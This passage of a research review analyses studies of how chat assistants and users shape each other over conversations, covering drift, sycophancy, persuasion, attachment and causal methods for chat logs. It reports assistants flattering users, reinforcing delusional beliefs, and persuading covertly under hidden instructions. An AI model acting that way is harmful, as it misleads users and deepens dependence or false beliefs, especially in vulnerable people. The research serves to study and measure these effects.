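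Editing a model's replies while keeping the user's messages fixed is a more direct test. When Li and colleagues replaced replies with "Acknowledged" in the experiments described earlier, 303 of 595 failed tasks became successes, but 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. In the 40 conversations they also reran unedited, the final answers scored .358 higher with the replacements. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) calls this kind of problem "self-anchored drift". In its experiments, hiding a smaller Qwen model's earlier commitments from it helped mainly where the model had become anchored to its own wrong answer. A model's own words can therefore change what it does next, at least on tasks with right answers.

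### Does drift settle at a fixed level?

Self-influence could make drift grow without limit. *Drift No More?* argues that drift instead settles at an equilibrium. The paper describes divergence from its reference model, GPT-4.1, with the recurrence

*D*(*t*+1) = *D*(*t*) + *g*(*D*(*t*)) + *η*(*t*) − *δ*(*t*),

where *D*(*t*) is the divergence at turn *t*, *g* is any systematic tendency to rise or fall from that level, *η* is random variation, and *δ* is the effect of a reminder. To estimate the equilibrium, the researchers fitted a straight line to the changes:

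*D*(*t*+1) − *D*(*t*) = *a* + *b* × *D*(*t*) + noise.

The average change is zero when *D* = −*a*/*b*. For Llama-3.1-70B, *a* was 15.507 and *b* was −1.049, so the equilibrium was 14.8.

The researchers used two tasks. In one, models rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules, such as a formal tone, while new instructions increasingly conflicted with those rules. In the other, a customer-service simulation, the tested models played the customer, so the task measured drift in simulated users, not in assistants. Reminding the simulated customers of their goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered their average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised a judge model's ratings by 16% to 27%.

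Divergence did not grow steadily in either task, but the fitted line is weak evidence of a force that pulls the model back. Adding *D*(*t*) to both sides gives

*D*(*t*+1) = *a* + (1 + *b*) × *D*(*t*) + noise,

so 1 + *b* is the model's self-influence. For Llama-3.1-70B this is −.05, which means that divergence at one turn says almost nothing about divergence at the next. Random numbers scattered around a constant would also give a *b* of about −1.

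The effect of reminders on the fitted equilibrium is also unclear. The equilibrium fell from 20.4 to 17.6 with reminders for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B version. The smaller model's *b* with reminders was −2.444, so each departure from equilibrium would switch direction and grow by 44%, and the model would never settle. Each line appears to be fitted to only seven turn-to-turn changes, too few to establish how drift develops over a long conversation.

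### The user's latest message

Lu and colleagues measured drift on a scale they call the Assistant Axis. They had three open models play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role under five prompts. They then averaged each model's internal activations for every role. The axis is the direction in those activations from the average across the roles the model fully adopted to the average for its default character. A reply's position along the axis shows how close the model is to its usual helpful character.

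The researchers tested this interpretation by pushing the activations along the axis. They gave Qwen 3 32B the role of an economist and asked it where it came from. Without the push, it replied that it was a language model developed in China. When they pushed it away from its default, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

They then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with other models playing the users. The tested models stayed close to their default when the topic was coding or writing, but drifted in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. To find out why, the researchers converted 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings and used a linear regression to predict the position of the next reply. As noted earlier, the messages explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position but only about 10% of the variation in the change from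 the previous reply. These kinds of message had the clearest effects:

| Keeps the model near its default | Moves it away |
|---|---|
| Asking for a bounded task, such as writing a checklist | Pressing it to reflect on its own processes |
| Asking a technical question | Demanding that it describe inner experiences |
| Asking it to edit or refine a text | Asking it to write in a particular author's voice |
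| Asking for practical instructions | Disclosing emotional vulnerability |

Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message "rather than where it was before". Their regression can't compare these two influences because it did not include the model's previous position. Suppose a reply's position is *b* times the previous position, plus an effect of the latest message and some random variation. The two invented cases below produce the same results in both of Lu and colleagues' regressions.

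| | No self-influence | Strong self-influence |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence (*b*) | 0 | .7 |
| Correlation between successive user messages | .55 | .85 |
| Variation in position that the latest message explains | 65% | 65% |
| Variation in the change that the latest message explains | 10% | 10% |
| Correlation between successive replies | .36 | .92 |

In the second case, the latest message is a good predictor partly because it resembles the earlier messages, whose effects persist through the model's own replies. Only the last row distinguishes the two cases. An evaluator can calculate that row from the same conversations, or add the previous position to the regression.

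### Copying the user's personality

*Chameleon LLMs* (Xing, Niu and Srivastava, 2025) provides stronger evidence that users can cause drift, because it assigned the simulated user's personality at random. GPT-4o mini played users with one of 100 exaggerated personalities, such as "Chronically Cynical", in 1,000 conversations with each of seven chatbots. Both sides answered a 50-item personality questionnaire, sent ten messages each, and then answered the questionnaire again.

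Chatbots tended to shift towards the user's personality. The average correlation between the user's score and the chatbot's shift was .38 for agreeableness, .34 for conscientiousness and .31 for extraversion. Even the largest of these accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the shift. When GPT-4o mini was the chatbot, telling it not to imitate the user did not significantly reduce the effect.

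In 100 longer conversations with one chatbot, most of the shift came early. Extraversion and emotional stability levelled off within five exchanges, while conscientiousness kept changing for up to ten. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in wording, with a large first adjustment.

Xing and colleagues found that a chatbot's score before the conversation best predicted its shift. This may not be self-influence, because the shift is the later score minus the earlier one, so a score that happens to be high at first will tend to fall. They found no significant relation between the chatbot's initial personality and the user's shift, but their simulated users were instructed to maintain a personality, so this result is weak evidence about whether people would change.

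### Stored information about the user

Assistants can also adapt to what they know about a user from earlier conversations. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* with 38 American students, who used a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks in place of their usual assistant. Each student had one continuous conversation with it, averaging 90 queries.

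The researchers then gave five models ten descriptions of personal conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" They adapted these from online posts in which other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The models answered without context, with a student's full chat history, or with a memory profile (a summary of the student drawn from that history). The last two columns show the change in percentage points.

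| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | With chat history | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Chat history can raise sycophancy even when it contains no information about the user. Jain and colleagues also tested synthetic conversations of the same length without personal details. These raised sycophancy by 9 points for Gemini, 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini and 15 for Llama. Subtracting these increases from those for real conversations leaves 3 points for Gemini, −1 for GPT 4.1 Mini and 10 for Llama. Even Llama's 10 points are uncertain, because it produced gibberish with many of the contexts, and the researchers had to exclude 55% of the synthetic ones and 38%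 of the real ones.

Memory profiles had much larger effects on three models, but the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information in the profile. Giving a model the instruction with an empty profile, or with another student's profile, would help separate their effects.

The students rated how closely the models' explanations of policy matched their own politics, on a scale from 1 to 4. Chat history made no significant difference on average, but explanations matched more closely when the model could infer the student's views. Compared with no inference, very accurate inference raised the rating by about .4 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and .24 for GPT 4.1 Mini. A model may therefore become more agreeable after almost any long context, but it can mirror a user's politics only if the context reveals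 them.

### Latest message or own past?

Lu and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Mehta and colleagues' estimates from the chat logs of people with delusions. Mehta and colleagues estimated that the chatbot's accumulated influence on itself averaged 1.09 log-odds, compared with 0.24 for the user's influence on the chatbot.

The results differ partly because the studies report different quantities. In the logs, one delusional user message affects the chatbot's next reply more than one delusional chatbot reply does (1.25 log-odds against .95), so the two studies are compatible on the effect of single messages. But Lu and colleagues reported explained variation, and the studies still conflict when the logs are summarized with a similar measure. The means and relative spreads that Mehta and colleagues report imply a variance of about 1.83 for the chatbot's influence on itself and .32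 for the user's influence on it.

The length of the conversations also explains little of it, if the estimates from the logs are right. Self-influence in the logs has a half-life of about 2.5 turns, so it reaches 74% of its maximum after five delusional replies in a row and 98% after 15. Lu and colleagues' conversations were long enough for strong self-influence to appear.

Differences between models could matter more. Lu and colleagues tested versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama, while most of the participants whose model was known had used GPT-4o. Ko and Geiping's results suggest that some models follow a partner much more than others do, but they tested the smaller version of GPT-4o, not GPT-4o.

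The users also differed. A simulated user often writes a complete message that makes the topic and mood clear, but a person may write only "go on", so the assistant has to rely on earlier text. In real chats, Huang and colleagues classed only 36.4% of user messages after the first as self-contained. The delusion logs also probably over-represent chatbots that persisted with a delusional story.

The two studies also measured different properties. A model's general character may change as soon as the user asks for code instead of comfort, while a particular false claim can remain in the transcript and come up again whenever the topic does. An assistant could therefore return to its usual tone and still treat the plot as real.

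The most convincing explanation is that neither study controlled for what the other measured. Lu and colleagues used the full content of the user's message but left out the model's previous position. Mehta and colleagues included both sides' histories but reduced every message to a yes/no label and did not control for the topic. If a user asks "What should we do about the mission?", the label may be "no" even though the question invites a delusional answer. The analysis would then attribute that answer to the chatbot's earlier delusional replies instead of the user's question.

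### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could begin by reanalysing the existing conversations, adding the model's previous position to Lu and colleagues' regression and an embedding of the user's latest message to Mehta and colleagues' model. If the latest message still dominates in the first and self-influence still dominates in the second, missing controls don't explain why the two results differ. Only researchers with access to the delusion transcripts could do the second analysis, because Mehta and colleagues plan to release the labels without the text.

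A decisive test would extend the editing test proposed earlier by also changing the user's latest message. The evaluator would start from a history in which only the assistant's last three replies endorse a delusion, and replace those replies with neutral ones in some copies. The evaluator would then make the user's latest message either delusional or neutral, and generate many replies to each of the four combinations. The table shows the predicted rate of delusional replies for each combination, based on Mehta and colleagues' estimates for an average participant.

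| Assistant's last three replies | User's latest message | If the estimates are causal | If the assistant's past has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 7% | 7% |
| Neutral | Delusional | 21% | 21% |
| Delusional | Neutral | 42% | 7% |
| Delusional | Delusional | 71% | 21% |

The evaluator should score every reply for delusion and for position on the Assistant Axis, which can only be measured in an open model. If the assistant's past affects the delusion score but hardly moves its position on the axis, the conflict comes from measuring different properties. If both scores show the same pattern, the evaluator can repeat the test with other models, histories of 5, 15 and 50 exchanges, and messages from real and simulated users. Adding a memory profile to half the copies would show whether stored information makes the assistant more responsive to the user's latest message or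 only more agreeable in general.

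## How far users are moved, and which users

An evaluator can't copy a person, so the best evidence about users comes from experiments that assign people to assistants at random.

### An experiment that scored both sides

Jiang and colleagues scored the opinions of both the person and the chatbot in debates on 50 topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. Some people read a fixed statement opposing their view and could search the web. Others debated a GPT-4o chatbot that opposed their view, for at least ten minutes and five messages. For a third group, the chatbot also had each person's demographic details, general opinions and initial argument. The table shows the average absolute change in opinion on a five-point scale.

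| | Fixed statement | Standard chatbot | Personalised chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 83 | 84 | 82 |
| Change in the person | .75 | .87 | .93 |
| Change in the chatbot | None possible | 1.19 | 1.48 |

The paper reports analysing 259 of the 266 people recruited, but its three groups add up to 249. Its analyses of the conversations cover 166 people, which matches the combined size of the two chatbot groups, so 249 is probably right.

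After adjustment for topic, people's opinions changed .12 points more with the standard chatbot than with the statement, and .18 points more with the personalised one. Neither difference was significant, though given the standard errors, the true differences could be as large as about half a point. People who read the statement also saw an opposing argument, so the comparison shows that debating a chatbot added little to reading. It doesn't show that chatbots have no effect on people's opinions.

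Absolute change is also a poor measure of persuasion, because it counts movement towards and away from a view equally. Suppose that of 100 people who read the statement, 38 end a point closer to its view, 38 end a point further away, and 24 don't move. The average absolute change is .76, although the group's average view has not changed. Now suppose a chatbot wins over 25 of the people who would have moved away, so that 63 end a point closer and 13 a point further away. The group's average view has moved half a point towards the chatbot's, but the average absolute change is still .76.

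The chatbot's larger change is hard to interpret for other reasons. The researchers had told it to oppose the person, so it started about 3.5 points away on a scale where the maximum distance is 4, and almost any change would bring it closer. They measured its final stance by asking it for a rating after the debate. A model that argues one side on instruction may give a more moderate rating when asked for its opinion, whatever the user wrote. To separate this effect from the user's influence, an evaluator could ask for the same rating after a chat with a user who took no position.

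Conversations varied a good deal around the averages. The paper attributes most of the movement to the person in 43 of the 166 conversations, though random changes in ratings would produce some of these cases. It also reports that, among the 73 people whose opinion had changed by the end, people changed their stance 83% of the time after the chatbot asked them to consider real organisations or sources. Because this figure excludes people whose opinion hadn't changed, it can't show that the tactic changed anyone's mind.

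### One open conversation

Experiments that measure change in a known direction find much larger effects. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation. Each person was randomly assigned to talk with an AI model arguing for the proposal, a human arguing for it, or a chatbot discussing something non-political. The persuasive conversations had a median of six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes.

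| Persuader | Gain in agreement over the non-political chat (points) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | 13.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It averaged 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and replied almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to human message length and reply speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

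These results contradict those of Jiang and colleagues less than they seem to. Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuasion with a neutral chat instead of an opposing text, and random changes in opposite directions cancelled out in their average. They also told the AI to persuade with information, a strategy that earlier work had found most effective.

The size of the effect depends on the model and its instructions. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss with a model a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, but they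 were much worse at promoting it when instructed to give only accurate information.

Most of the effect of one conversation fades. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, and 2,782 of them rated the same proposals. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, people who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than people who had a neutral chat, while those who talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. An evaluator who measures only at the end of a chat will therefore record a good deal of change that is too brief to matter as drift.

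### Eight weeks of covert argument

In ordinary use, nobody assigns the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly formed three groups for the next eight:

- 1,422 people had an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, whenever the subject fitted naturally and at most once per conversation
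- 1,106 had the ordinary assistant
- 632 had the ordinary assistant, followed by one openly persuasive conversation on the subject in the final survey.

The covert assistant moved opinion by .034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by .36. The researchers estimate that if the policy were on a ballot, these effects would shift the vote by 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point estimate is not distinguishable from 0, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

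Part of the explanation is that the covert assistant rarely found an opening. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service. To estimate the effect on people who did receive an argument, they divided the overall effect by the increase in the share of people who received one:

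.034 / .51 ≈ .07 standard deviations.

This assumes that the hidden instructions affected only people who received an argument. The result is still about a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so the rarity of arguments can't fully explain the difference. The arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words in sentences naming the policy per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

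Timing may also explain part of the gap. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but a covert argument could have been weeks old by the final survey. The covert effect was .099 among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, and .059 among those with an opening in the last seven days. People in these groups had chosen what to talk about, so the researchers warn against reading the figures as causal. But in an earlier test on the same service, they asked people to discuss social media with an assistant that was either favourable or balanced. The favourable one moved opinion by .168 standard deviations, and .101 remained three weeks later. They did not measure how long the effect of the open conversation about basic income lasted.

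Users with the covert assistant were slightly more likely than other users to think their assistant was trying to persuade them, and slightly less inclined to keep using it.

Having few chances to influence users protects them only on subjects they seldom raise. A user who believes there is a plot against them at their workplace may bring it up in every chat, which gives an agreeable assistant a chance to reinforce that belief each time.

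### Agreement instead of argument

Agreement alone may strengthen the belief of someone who already believes in a plot. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on the effect of agreement, with 2,405 people. In one, which first appeared in a 2025 preprint, 800 people recalled a real conflict with someone in their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that endorsed their behaviour or one that did not.

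On scales from 1 to 7, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than other participants did. They were also 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The agreeable chatbot mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain these differences. People still rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

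Political opinions seem to respond differently. The study *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* had chatbots try to strengthen people's views, weaken them, or talk about something non-political. The conversations lowered people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that a chatbot could raise it.

One possible reason is that Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts, where people had more room to change their minds than on a familiar political issue. Another is that they compared an agreeable chatbot with one that withheld agreement, so the 1.04-point difference could mean that agreement made people surer of themselves, that the other chatbot made them less sure, or some of each. If only disagreement has an effect, the two studies' results are consistent.

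The difference matters for the mutual-amplification hypothesis, which is true only if agreement makes users more certain than they would have been without it. An experiment with three groups would settle this for interpersonal conflicts. One group would discuss a conflict with an agreeable chatbot, another would discuss one with a critical chatbot, and the third would chat about something else. All participants would rate their conflict before and after the chat.

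### A month with one assistant

Two longer studies measured attachment to AI instead of opinions. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, controlled how strongly an assistant encouraged its user to befriend it. They found a direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-70B that corresponded to humour, claims of feelings, self-disclosure and similar behaviour. They made five versions of the assistant, from cold and formal to very warm, by adding a multiple of that direction, from −1 to +1. Users can't easily change this setting through conversation, so the method limits their influence on the assistant while the researchers measure the assistant's influence on them.

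They assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and returned a month later. On 100-point scales, the warm versions had these effects compared with the cold ones:

| Measure | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
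| Relying on the assistant | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 |

The warm versions were 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Over the same month, sadness at parting rose, especially with warmer versions, while the feeling of being understood declined. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as users wanting the assistant more while liking it less. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, so the end of the study may explain the rise as much as growing attachment does. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve psychological or social health.

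Attachment peaked at moderately warm settings and was lower at the warmest ones. The researchers place the median model released in 2025 at .28 on their scale, which is on the warm side of neutral.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested whether talking to an AI once makes people more likely to do it again. In two experiments, people chose whether to share an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then had a five-minute conversation with a randomly assigned partner. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a human's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it again, including those who had asked for a person.

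The same paper includes a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to an AI for about five minutes a day on personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. Their preferences shifted from people towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. A causal claim would need to rest on a comparison between assigned topics rather than on how much people chose to reveal, because those who revealed more may already have been warming to AI.

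### Why one score per user can't measure susceptibility

All these results are averages over many people. Susceptibility is how strongly a particular user responds to the assistant, and it is tempting to read it off from how far that user's rating moved. But a rating can move for several reasons. For one user in one conversation,

change = *u* + (*β* + *s*) × *T* + error.

*T* is 1 if the assistant tried to persuade the user and 0 if the conversation was neutral. *u* is how much this user's ratings tend to change without persuasion, *β* is the assistant's average effect, and *s* is how far its effect on this user differs from that average. The user's susceptibility is *β* + *s*. A single before-and-after score gives only the sum of these parts.

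Suppose that an assistant moves people by 12 points on average, that its effect varies between them with a standard deviation of 5, and that ratings also vary randomly from one occasion to the next with a standard deviation of 15. To keep the example simple, *u* is 0 for everyone. Differences in susceptibility then account for 25 / (25 + 225) = 10% of the variation in change scores. If one user moves 40 points, the best estimate of the assistant's effect on that user is

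12 + .10 × (40 − 12) = 14.8 points.

Nearly all of that user's unusually large change was probably chance. An evaluator who labeled the users whose ratings changed most as susceptible would mostly be choosing people whose ratings had changed by chance.

To fix this, evaluators can have each user take part in several persuasive and several neutral conversations, on different issues and in random order. Averaging the results for each kind reduces the error, and subtracting one average from the other removes *u*. With the numbers above, each user would need 18 conversations of each kind for true differences between users to make up half of the variation in the results. Few people would sit through 36 conversations, so evaluators will usually be able to estimate only how much susceptibility varies across a group, not exactly which members are susceptible.

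Existing data could support such an estimate. In Hackenburg and colleagues' policy experiments, each person had about four conversations. The published model gives every listener a separate baseline, which corresponds to *u*, but it assumes that an AI has the same effect on everyone. Adding *s* would show how much that effect varies between listeners. The researchers did estimate how much human persuaders within a group differ, and found very little variation after allowing for chance.

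If the assistant affects some people more than others, change scores should usually vary more in the group that talked to it than in the control group. Researchers can check for this even with only one score per user. In the example, the standard deviations would be 15.8 and 15, a difference so small that detecting it reliably takes nearly 3,000 people per group.

In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the published averages and standard deviations imply a mean squared change of 1.72 for people who read the statement, 2.10 for those who used the standard chatbot and 2.56 for those who used the personalised one. Personalisation may have moved a few people a long way or everyone a little, or the increase may be due to chance. The groups, of about 80 people each, are too small to show which explanation is right.

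Even a good estimate of susceptibility applies only to the assistant and the kind of opinion that the researchers tested.

### What is known about who moves more

A moderator is anything that changes the size of an effect. Claims about moderators rest on three kinds of evidence, which support different conclusions.

| What researchers did | Example | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly varied the assistant or the topic | Emotional topics raised reliance on the assistant by 8.6 points compared with political ones | The topic changes how people respond on average |
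| Randomly assigned the assistant, then compared existing groups of people | AI had a larger advantage over human persuaders among people who knew less about the issue | The groups respond differently, though perhaps for another reason |
| Compared people by how much they used AI | Heavy AI users were 11 times more likely to have sought companionship or emotional support from it | Heavy use and seeking support go together |

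The first kind of evidence is the most informative about design. Kirk and colleagues, who found the effect of emotional topics, also varied whether the assistant could use the person's chat history. This personalisation made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the assistant.

The second kind comes closest to identifying susceptible users, but it has produced few firm results. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 14 characteristics of their listeners, and only knowledge of the issue and initial opinion clearly changed the AI's advantage over human persuaders. The advantage was 8.7 points among people who were initially fairly opposed to the proposal and 3.7 among those who were fairly favourable. Part of this difference may arise because someone who starts at 90 out of 100 can rise only 10 points. These tests also measure the AI's advantage over people, not its total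 effect, so a listener who is highly but equally susceptible to both would not stand out.

Which users move more can also depend on how the assistant argues. In the basic-income experiment, the open conversation moved supporters of the policy more than opponents (.42 versus .22 standard deviations). The covert assistant moved opponents more (.057 versus .022), perhaps because arguments for the policy were easier to slip into a conversation than arguments against it.

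Most comparisons between groups of users are too imprecise to settle much. When a sample is split into two equal groups, the difference between their effects has roughly twice the standard error of the overall effect. People who trusted the covert assistant beforehand moved .060 standard deviations and those who did not moved .021, but a gap that size could easily be chance (p = .38). Effects were larger among people who had used the service most before the experiment, though most differences between subgroups were not clear either.

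Cheng and colleagues conclude from their experiments that anyone can be susceptible to an agreeable chatbot, because the average effect barely changed when they accounted for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI. This makes it unlikely that a small, easily identified group produced the whole effect. It doesn't show that everyone moved by a similar amount, because people can differ greatly in ways a questionnaire misses.

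Correlations with heavy use are the weakest evidence about susceptibility. People may use an assistant heavily because it has affected them, or because they were already lonely or preoccupied, as in the surveys of loneliness. Velez and colleagues used a better test of whether more exposure means more influence. They ran each person's pre-experiment conversations through the covert assistant and counted how often it would have raised basic income. This count predicts exposure but can't be a result of the persuasion, because it uses only earlier conversations. The third of people with the highest counts later had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, against .78 for the third with the lowest, but they were no more persuaded. The test covers a narrow range of exposure, so it is weak evidence about people who discuss one belief with an assistant hundreds of times.

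These trials also provide little evidence about delusions. They recruited mostly from the general public and measured political views, quarrels and attachment. The few people at risk of psychosis could respond very differently without visibly changing the average.

### How an ideal reasoner can spiral

In a formal model by Chandra and colleagues (2026), even an ideal reasoner, who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, can spiral into false beliefs when talking with an agreeable chatbot. This suggests that users who spiral do not necessarily reason badly.

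A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user thinks there is a 60% chance (odds of 1.5 to 1) that colleagues are plotting, but there is no plot. Each relevant fact about the office has a 60% chance of being suspicious if there is a plot and a 40% chance if there isn't, so a suspicious fact should multiply the user's odds by 1.5 and a reassuring one should divide them by 1.5.

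Before each reply, the chatbot finds two true facts and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, so 40% of its replies contain a suspicious fact. An agreeable chatbot reports a fact that fits the user's current leaning whenever it finds one. While the user leans towards believing in a plot, the chance that at least one of the two facts is suspicious is 1 − .6 × .6 = .64, so 64% of its replies point towards a plot that doesn't exist.

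| After 20 replies | Suspicious facts | Reassuring facts | User's belief in the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial chatbot | 8 | 12 | 23% |
| Agreeable chatbot | 13 | 7 | 94% |

The table uses typical numbers of facts, and individual conversations vary. Every user's belief in the plot would eventually fall back to 50% or below with the impartial chatbot, but with the agreeable one, about 44% of users would never fall back that far and would grow ever more certain. The rest would reach 50%, and if they then began to doubt the plot, the chatbot would start selecting reassuring facts instead. Two users with the same starting belief and reasoning ability can therefore end up with opposite convictions because of which facts happened to come first. A study that compared them afterwards might wrongly conclude that one was more susceptible.

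This user's one mistake is to assume that the chatbot picks facts at random. A user who knew exactly how it chose them would give a suspicious fact less weight, multiplying the odds by .84/.64, or about 1.3. A reassuring fact would count for more, because the chatbot reports one only when it has found nothing suspicious. That user would have at most an 8% chance of ever becoming 95% certain of the plot. Real users don't know the rule, so they have to work out how agreeable the chatbot is from the same replies they are using to judge the plot, and it is hard to tell a chatbot that keeps agreeing with them from one that is right.

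## Combining chat logs and randomised replies in one evaluation

An evaluation can combine chat logs with persuasion experiments by randomising single replies within an ordinary chat. Chat logs record how a user and an assistant change from message to message, but nobody controlled what either side wrote. Persuasion experiments do control the assistant, but most compare whole conversations. Randomising replies solves some, but not all, of the problems that random intercepts do not solve.

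### What random intercepts leave in

A random intercept removes stable differences but not a cause that changes during the chat (Sorjonen and Melin, 2025, *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression*). *Realizing the potential of mobile interventions for education* gives the example of a student who may become more aroused just before switching between media, but only because the student already wants a distraction. In a chat, bad economic news might break while a user is discussing savings with an assistant that can search the web, and both could write gloomier messages after reading it. The company might also update the model partway through a long log. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of personal questions people ask chatbots, could not fully separate changes in its users from changes in the models they used.

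Users' reactions also create a problem because they shape the replies users receive. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine a therapist and an internet troll who are randomly assigned to the same rude chatbot. The therapist calms the conversation down and the troll escalates it, so they read very different replies. If the troll finishes with less faith in democracy, the hostile replies may be the cause, or they may only reflect the kind of person who provoked them.

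Users can also leave because of a reply. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared logged conversations in which a model refused a request with ones in which the same model answered a nearly identical request. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to write again. The other 6 showed no clear effect.

If disagreement drives users away, measuring only those who stay will overstate how much the whole group was persuaded. Suppose a chatbot moves 50 of 100 users by 1 point and leaves the other 50 unmoved, and half of the unmoved users then quit. The average change is 0.67 points among the 75 who remain, but 0.5 points among all 100.

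Donated logs add another source of selection bias. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), only 237 of 1,131 people surveyed contributed their chats. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of publicly shared conversations, probably over-represents those that users thought appropriate or valuable. People who believe a chatbot harmed them share different kinds of conversations, which can distort estimates of influence.

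Suppose the user and the assistant each shift sharply in 20% of chats, independently of each other, and people donate only chats in which at least one of them shifted. Among the donated chats, the user shifted in 20% of those where the assistant shifted and in all of those where it didn't. An analyst could wrongly conclude that a shift by the assistant makes a shift by the user less likely.

### Three turns in causal order

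In a three-turn example, the assistant replies, the user answers and the assistant replies again. The user then rates how sure they are of a belief.

| Cause | What it can affect |
|---|---|
| First reply | User's message, second reply, final rating |
| User's message | Second reply, final rating |
| Second reply | Final rating |
| User's mood (unrecorded) | User's message, final rating |

To estimate the effect of the second reply, an evaluator has to adjust for the user's message, which affects both that reply and the rating. But adjusting for it removes the part of the first reply's effect that passes through the message. *Making fair comparisons in pregnancy medication safety studies* calls this a "double bind". For example, severe depression makes a pregnant woman more likely to take antidepressants, but earlier antidepressant use also affects how severe her depression is.

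The loss can be large. For the pair in the actor-partner example with self-influence of .8 on both sides, *p* = .2 and *q* = .3, making the first reply 1 point more certain makes the user's second message after it .33 points more certain. A regression that holds the message in between fixed would give an estimate of .16.

Adjusting for the user's message can also make an effect appear where none exists. A warm reply and a good mood both make the user's message more cheerful. Among users who wrote equally cheerful messages, those who received a colder reply were probably in a better mood. If their mood also raises their final rating, the cold reply will appear to have helped.

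### Weighting a log

Epidemiologists use marginal structural models to escape the double bind. Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020), in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, date their introduction to 2000. For two treatments, a simple version is

average outcome = *α* + *β*₁*a*₁ + *β*₂*a*₂,

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are 1 if everyone receives the treatment at that time and 0 if nobody does. *Statistical Methods to Adjust for Treatment Switching in Real‐World Clinical Studies* explains the name: the model is "marginal" because it describes an average over the population, and "structural" because it describes what would happen under a given treatment.

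Analysts usually estimate the model by weighting. At each time step, they give each person a weight of 1 divided by the probability of the treatment that person received, given their history. They then multiply each person's weights across time, so people who received an unusual treatment for their history count for more.

Shinozaki and Suzuki created a hypothetical cohort of 15,000 people in which the treatment's true effect is known. People could be exposed to the treatment at two times, and the first exposure changed a risk factor that influenced the second exposure.

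| Method | Risk if never exposed | Risk if exposed twice | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 66% | 48% | −18 |
| Ignoring the risk factor | 39% | 51% | +12 |
| Ordinary adjustment for it | 59% | 59% | 0 |
| Weighting | 66% | 48% | −18 |

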